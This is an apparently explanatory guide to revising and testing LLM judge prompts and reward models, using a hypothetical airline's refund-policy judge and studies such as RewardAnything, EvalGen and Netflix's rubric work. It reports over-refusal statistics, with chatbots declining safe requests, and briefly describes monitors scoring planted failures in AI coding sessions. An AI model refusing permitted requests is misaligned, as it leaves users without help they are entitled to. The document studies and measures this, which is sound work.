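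The resulting chatbot balanced safety and helpfulness better than one trained on human safety ratings. When people evaluated the two, the chatbot trained with rules avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and answered 97.0% of safe requests. The one trained on human ratings avoided unsafe content every time but answered only 84.7% of safe requests. Mu and colleagues also added the rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, which made the chatbot safer and reduced its unnecessary refusals by 10%. This test is the closest of these to Fliggy's situation, and it suggests that rules can correct a reward model whose data no longer match the policy.

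But the method needs a capable grader. The smallest model they tried classified the statements correctly only 44% of the time, compared with 94% for the largest. They expect the method to work less well for subjective tasks such as essay writing, and suggest using human preferences for those tasks, with rules for specific requirements.

More recent reward models read the whole standard each time they score. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that takes a written principle, a request and several replies, reasons about the replies, then scores and ranks them. To apply the ban, Fliggy could write: "First prefer replies that offer no contact after the call. Among those, prefer the more persuasive." Yu and colleagues found that principles with clear priorities and structured rules generally worked best.

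RewardAnything put pairs of replies in the right order 81.9% of the time when tested on 50 principles that weren't in its training data, compared with 71.3% for the same model before training and 63–71% for three conventional reward models. GPT-4.1 reached 82.5%. The correct orders came from a consensus of four language models, including GPT-4.1, and people only checked the results. This favours both GPT-4.1 and RewardAnything, which learned from similar consensus rankings. The principles covered general qualities such as tone and structure, so it is unclear how well the model would apply a company's refund or contact policy.

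Yu and colleagues also used it to train a chatbot to refuse harmful requests more gently. The training used one written principle and 2,000 requests, with no new preference data. After training, the chatbot refused slightly fewer safe requests, and more of its necessary refusals offered an alternative.

For a quality that is hard to describe, examples may work better than a principle. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a reward model that infers the standard from a few preference pairs supplied with the replies it has to compare. More examples raised its accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench from 60.5% to 70.8%. RewardAnything reached 86.4% on the same benchmark with a written principle, but it is at least twice the size, so the comparison doesn't show that principles are better than examples. Fliggy could use such a model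 to score tone, with a dozen replies from its best negotiators as examples, but at about 70% accuracy it shouldn't be the only scorer.

A small trained model can also apply a written policy with little compute. CoPE has 9 billion parameters, runs on a single consumer graphics card and labels content according to whatever policy it is given. Chakrabarti and colleagues, some of whom work for the company that makes CoPE, report that it equals or beats frontier models in seven areas of harmful content. It responds in under 200 milliseconds, but they say real-time filtering requires less than 100.

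Some teams already have a trained classifier and can't easily replace it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes a way to adapt one without changing its weights. Small additional models use the classifier's internal state to estimate which verdicts are wrong under the new policy, then correct them. The team fine-tunes the classifier only if this repair isn't good enough. The tests used single English messages and simulated policy changes, so the results are weak evidence for long dialogues. It still makes sense to try the repair first because it needs fewer resources than fine-tuning.

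### When to choose each

For the ban on outside contact, Fliggy should edit the judge prompt, because the rule is easy to state and anyone with the transcript can check the verdict. Most compliance rules are like this, and the case for a prompt is strongest when they change often. If a fault always appears in the same few words, a rule in code is even better.

Relabelling and retraining make more sense when people can recognise the better reply but can't explain what makes it better, as with a negotiator's tone. They also suit a standard that will stay the same for months and a scorer that has to run millions of times. If the volume is high and the rules keep changing, a small trained model that takes the rules as input is worth testing, provided the team has enough labelled dialogues to check whether it follows the rules.

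A team that has both a judge and a reward model may need to update both, but not at the same time. If Fliggy's preference data favour call-backs, the reward model will keep rewarding them after the judge prompt has changed. In REPO, a 20-point deduction may be too small to outweigh that reward. Fliggy could raise the penalty for now and correct the preference data the next time it retrains the reward model. If the agent still offers to call back after several rounds of training with the higher penalty, Fliggy should correct the data and retrain the reward model sooner.

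## Testing an edited judge prompt before use

An edit to a judge prompt takes minutes, so it is easy to release one that fixes the case its author had in mind and spoils verdicts elsewhere. Suppose the airline decides that "You'll have it back by Friday" does count as promising a card refund. It adds this line to its card refunds criterion:

> Saying when the money will arrive, as in "You'll have it back by Friday", counts as promising a card refund unless the agent has made clear that it means travel credit.

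Before using the new prompt to score live chats, the airline should run the old and new prompts on the same labelled chats and look at every verdict that changes.

### What to record as a version

A verdict depends on more than the prompt, so the record of each version should include the full prompt, the exact judge model, the temperature, the number of runs and the rule for combining them into one verdict, the booking data given to the judge, and the code that reads the judge's output. A change to any of these makes a new version.

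The code that reads the judge's answers is the easiest part to forget when testing an edited prompt. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. When a weak judge was paired with a much stronger one, accuracy rose by as much as 0.32 between the opening round and the final verdict. But if the code couldn't read a judge's opening answer, it recorded a vote for answer A. Because the logs didn't keep the original text, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the debate and how much from unreadable answers.

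### Predicting the changes

The team should write down which verdicts the edit ought to change before it runs anything. Afterwards, it is too easy to find a reason why each changed verdict is an improvement. For the new line, the note could be this:

> Verdicts should change from pass to fail for chats about non-refundable tickets in which the agent says when the money will arrive and never mentions credit. All other verdicts should stay the same, including those for chats in which the agent gives a date for travel credit, and all verdicts on style and progress.

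The chats with a date for travel credit are near misses, similar enough to the target that a badly worded line in the prompt would make the judge flag them too.

### Old labels and criteria drift

Some human labels go out of date when a rule changes. If people passed 25 of the labelled chats because they didn't treat a date as a promise, but the edited prompt does, the judge will fail those chats and appear to make 25 mistakes. Someone has to relabel them before the test.

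Standards can also shift without anyone deciding to change them. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a language model's outputs and asks the user to grade some of the outputs as good or bad. The researchers had the model list the well-known people and things mentioned in tweets. The developers kept revising their criteria as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift.

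Some developers added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two of them at first rejected any list with an entry that wasn't a proper noun, but after reading more lists they wanted to require only that most entries were proper nouns. One of the two also twice gave bad grades to outputs that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

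Shankar and colleagues conclude that people can't settle all their criteria before they start grading. They also doubt that more time would have helped, because the criteria depended on which outputs people read. The study was small, and participants had at most 40 minutes with the tool. Changing criteria are probably a bigger problem for style than for refund policy, because a policy has an owner who can settle a question for good. But policy criteria can also emerge during grading, since the airline had no view on giving dates until an agent gave one.

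Each human label therefore needs a date and the rubric version used. When a definition changes, people should relabel all the chats it could affect, without seeing either judge's verdicts. Relabelling only the chats where the new judge disagrees with the old label would favour the new judge, because labels could then change only towards its verdicts. The proper-noun case suggests that graders may also relax a standard because so many outputs fail it. If agents often promise money by Friday, the policy's owner should decide whether that is acceptable.

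### Choosing the chats

The team needs one set of labelled chats to use while editing the prompt and another that it doesn't look at until the final test. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix does this for judges that check its short explanations of why it recommends a title. Each of three essential criteria has its own judge. A model reads a judge's mistakes on one set of examples and rewrites the rubric. Netflix uses a second set to choose which rewrite to keep, and a third only to measure the result.

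Rewriting didn't always help. On one criterion, when the model rewriting the rubric received only the wrong verdicts, every rewrite made the judge worse at catching bad explanations, and the procedure returned to essentially the original rubric. Results improved when the model also received cases where the judge rejected an explanation for a different reason than the human raters did. The airline should likewise read the judge's reasons while editing, because a "fail" that cites the wrong turn is correct only by chance.

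Say the airline keeps 200 labelled refund chats for the final test. Forty are chats that the edit targets, and the other 160 are a random sample of the rest. Near misses that the team searched for belong in the editing set, where the team can learn from them. If anyone reads the judge's mistakes on the 200 chats and then changes the prompt again, the next test needs new chats.

The test chats should also come from the traffic that the judge will score. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that rubric edits which pass a benchmark can still lower a judge's agreement with people on other data. An edit tested only on English refund chats may not be safe for chats in Spanish or about lost baggage.

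### Running the old version twice

The team runs the old version twice and the new version once on all 200 chats. As with wording sensitivity, the two runs of the old version show how many verdicts change when the prompt stays the same.

All three runs should take place at about the same time. Scale AI's *Smoothing Out LLM Variance* reports that results from an identical judge-based test could differ by as much as 10–15% from one day to the next. Someone who compares today's scores from the new prompt with last month's scores from the old one could mistake such a shift for an effect of the edit.

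A fresh run also matters because teams tend to collect test cases from the judge's past mistakes. The old judge passed the Friday chat in only 36% of runs. If the team picks ten chats like it because the judge passed them last month, rerunning the old version would "correct" about six of them, so an edit that had no effect would look like an improvement.

### McNemar's test

Suppose the two runs of the old prompt differ on 4 verdicts, while the new prompt's run differs from the second old run on 24. According to the human labels, 18 of those 24 changes are corrections and 6 are new mistakes. The gap between 24 and 4 suggests that the edit had an effect, but we still need to test whether the corrections outnumber the new mistakes by more than chance would explain.

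McNemar's test is made for this. It leaves out all the verdicts that stayed the same, since they don't favour either version, and compares only the two kinds of change:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(18 - 6)^2}{18 + 6} = \frac{144}{24} = 6.0, \qquad p \approx 0.014$$

If the edit made corrections and mistakes equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.4% of the time. The formula is approximate, and with so few changes it is better to calculate the exact chance of a split of 18 to 6 or worse, in either direction, from 24 tosses of a fair coin. That chance is 2.3%, which is still fairly good evidence of an improvement. Both calculations assume that the changes are independent, so the 24 verdicts should come from 24 different chats.

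The p-value also assumes that the team tested only one edit. If it tried ten and reported the best, a p-value of 0.014 would mean very little, because ten useless edits have about a 13% chance of producing at least one p-value that low. *Judging the Judges* tests nine ways of reducing bias on five judge models. One gain had a p-value of 0.004 but was no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. It would be simpler for the airline to choose among its ten drafts using the editing set, then run only the best one on the unseen chats.

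### Damage that the total hides

The 18 corrections and 6 mistakes could be spread over the three criteria like this:

| Criterion | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Card refunds | 16 | 0 |
| Response to bad news | 2 | 0 |
| Refund stages | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 18 | 6 |

The edit did what the airline wanted on card refunds, but it worsened scoring on the progress criterion, which it wasn't meant to change. Suppose that in all six chats it spoiled, the agent correctly confirmed a travel credit and gave the date it would arrive. The judge applies the new line's exemption to these chats when scoring card refunds, but on progress it now marks the confirmation as incorrect. A split of 0 to 6 has an exact p-value of 0.031. Even without a test, six mistakes of the same kind would be enough reason to hold the edit back.

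The total is also misleading because the edit targets a fifth of the test chats but might target only 1% of live ones. The new version corrected the verdicts on 16 of the 40 targeted chats. Among the other 160, it corrected 2 and spoiled 6. At those rates, it would correct about 33 verdicts and spoil about 74 in 2,000 live chats, so an edit that clearly passed the test would make the judge worse in use. These projections are rough because they rest on few changes, but the team should always work out the expected result for its real mix of chats.

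Judges often treat a rule differently depending on what surrounds it, so a line about refunds could affect another criterion. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judges 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's guidelines for its models. Each judge scored every rule alone and again as part of the full set. Depending on the judge, verdicts shifted significantly on 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always towards leniency. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally considered safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given the full set.

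Liao and colleagues also compared the verdict on a whole set of rules with the verdict implied by scoring each rule alone. The two conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. Some of this increase is expected because more rules create more chances for a conflict. If each rule independently had a 1% chance of failing a conversation when judged alone but not when judged with the others, 57 rules would produce a conflict in 44% of otherwise clean conversations. The judges also ran at temperature 1, which adds random variation. Neither the number of rules nor the temperature explains why the shifts on single rules nearly all went in the same direction. The study had no human labels, so the lenient verdicts may sometimes have been the better ones.

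Requiring a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict reduced the conflicts for three of the six judges but increased them for two. Scoring each criterion in its own call, as Netflix does, is more reliable because editing one criterion then can't affect the scores for the others. A team that scores everything in one call has to retest every criterion after each edit.

Testing should also check that the criteria measure different things. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) reports correlations above 0.93 between judges' scores on different criteria in Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark for chatbots. If the airline's style and progress scores were that strongly correlated, the separate rows in the table would be much less informative.

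### Deciding whether to release

An edit can do damage that the test doesn't reveal. Even if the new version catches all 40 violations that the old version caught in the test, it could still miss up to about 7% of such violations in live traffic. The violations that would cost the airline the most should therefore have their own test set.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, uses this approach. Russell (2026) reports in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that most flags from the company's judges had become false alarms. The team softened the rubrics, chose a judge model for each criterion, and required several runs to agree before a judge could flag anything. It then tested the revised judges on two synthetic sets. It used one to measure how often they flagged a case, and the other, which contained only egregious failures, to check that they still caught them.

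The share of flags that were correct rose from 0.6% to 49%, which helps the analysts who read them, and all 21 judges caught every egregious failure. But the second set can't show whether the softer rubrics now miss milder failures, so the airline should include some borderline violations as well as the worst ones. The team also made three kinds of change, and the overall result doesn't show which of them helped.

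The airline could also run some general checks on both versions. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges recommends scoring the same output repeatedly, comparing the judge's scores with those of human experts using a chance-corrected measure, and using several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two models on the same output. These checks don't replace the paired test, because two versions can have the same kappa and make different mistakes. Lagonsin also reports that Google sees agreement between models as a way to spot a deteriorating judge without immediate human review. Tracking agreement can give an early warning, but it won't reveal errors that the models share.

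At Netflix, a person has to approve a new rubric before release, and the team keeps the previous one in case it needs to be restored. The airline's reviewer should get the list of predicted changes, the results for each criterion and the text of every spoiled chat. Reading all 24 changed verdicts takes perhaps an hour.

### Scores before and after an edit

Once the airline releases the judge prompt with the travel credit fix, the measured violation rate will probably rise. If the old version flagged 4% of refund chats and the new line flags another 1%, a chart of the weekly rate will jump from 4% to 5% even though the agent is behaving as before. Someone who doesn't know about the edit may conclude that the agent has got worse. An edit that removes false alarms would lower the rate and could hide a real decline in the agent's performance.

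Scores from two versions of the judge prompt don't belong on the same trend line unless the team rescores the old chats with the new version. If the new version flags 5% of both this month's and last month's chats, the agent hasn't changed. Rescoring a month's chats is cheap, but it works only if the team has kept everything the judge needs, including the tool calls and the policy that applied at the time. If the team can't rescore the old chats, it should start a new line on the chart and mark the date of the edit.

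Alternatively, the airline can keep the old prompt running on a sample of new chats for a few weeks. This is useful when it has already reported figures to someone outside the team and has to explain why they jumped.

### A new judge model needs the same test

Replacing the judge model can change verdicts on every criterion at once, so it needs the same test as an edit to the prompt. A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. Yang, Hou and Yang compared successive models in two families on four sets of judgements, using the exact McNemar test. Of 18 steps from one model to the next, only two brought a gain that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Both were from the smallest Qwen3 model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to the 4-billion-parameter one. None of the nine steps between MiniMax releases was significant even before the correction. These were not the strongest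 judges available, and small gains are hard to detect, but a team shouldn't assume that an upgrade will help on its own dialogues.

Changing the judge model can also change how severely chats are scored. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, planted failures in records of AI coding sessions and had models score 2,904 of these records against written severity levels. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to score more severely than Claude Sonnet and Opus. If the airline sends every chat above a certain severity to a person, a new judge model could send reviewers too many chats or almost none, so the airline would have to adjust the threshold when it changes the model.

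A prompt that suits one model may also help another less. In Soumik's tests, the same strategy raised agreement by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro were smaller and could have been due to chance. The airline should run the new model with the existing prompt before editing the prompt. If it changes both at once and the results get worse, it won't know which change to undo.

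### Checking again after release

Even an unchanged version needs new labels from time to time, because the dialogues change. During its online experiments, Netflix had people label about 300 explanations a week, with extra weight on new titles, where the judge was most likely to go wrong. At least three raters read each one, and the majority label counted as correct. Kong and colleagues then compared the judge's score on each measure with the raters' own scores:

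$$\text{judge's score} \geq \text{raters' mean} - 2 \times \text{raters' standard deviation}$$

If the judge falls below this limit, the team revises its rubric and tests it again. The limit drops when people disagree more, so a week of difficult cases doesn't count against the judge. But with only three raters, one careless rater can lower it a lot. If the raters catch 95%, 93% and 91% of the bad explanations, the judge has to catch at least 89%. If the third rater catches only 70%, the limit falls to 58%. A fixed minimum alongside the formula would keep the limit from falling that far.

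The judge stayed within the limit throughout a five-week trial, so the alarm has never gone off in live use. The weekly reading still turned up explanations that met every essential criterion but were confusing, and comparisons between stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultures. When such a pattern recurs, Netflix's experts revise the written guidelines that both the raters and the judges use, so that they apply the same standards.
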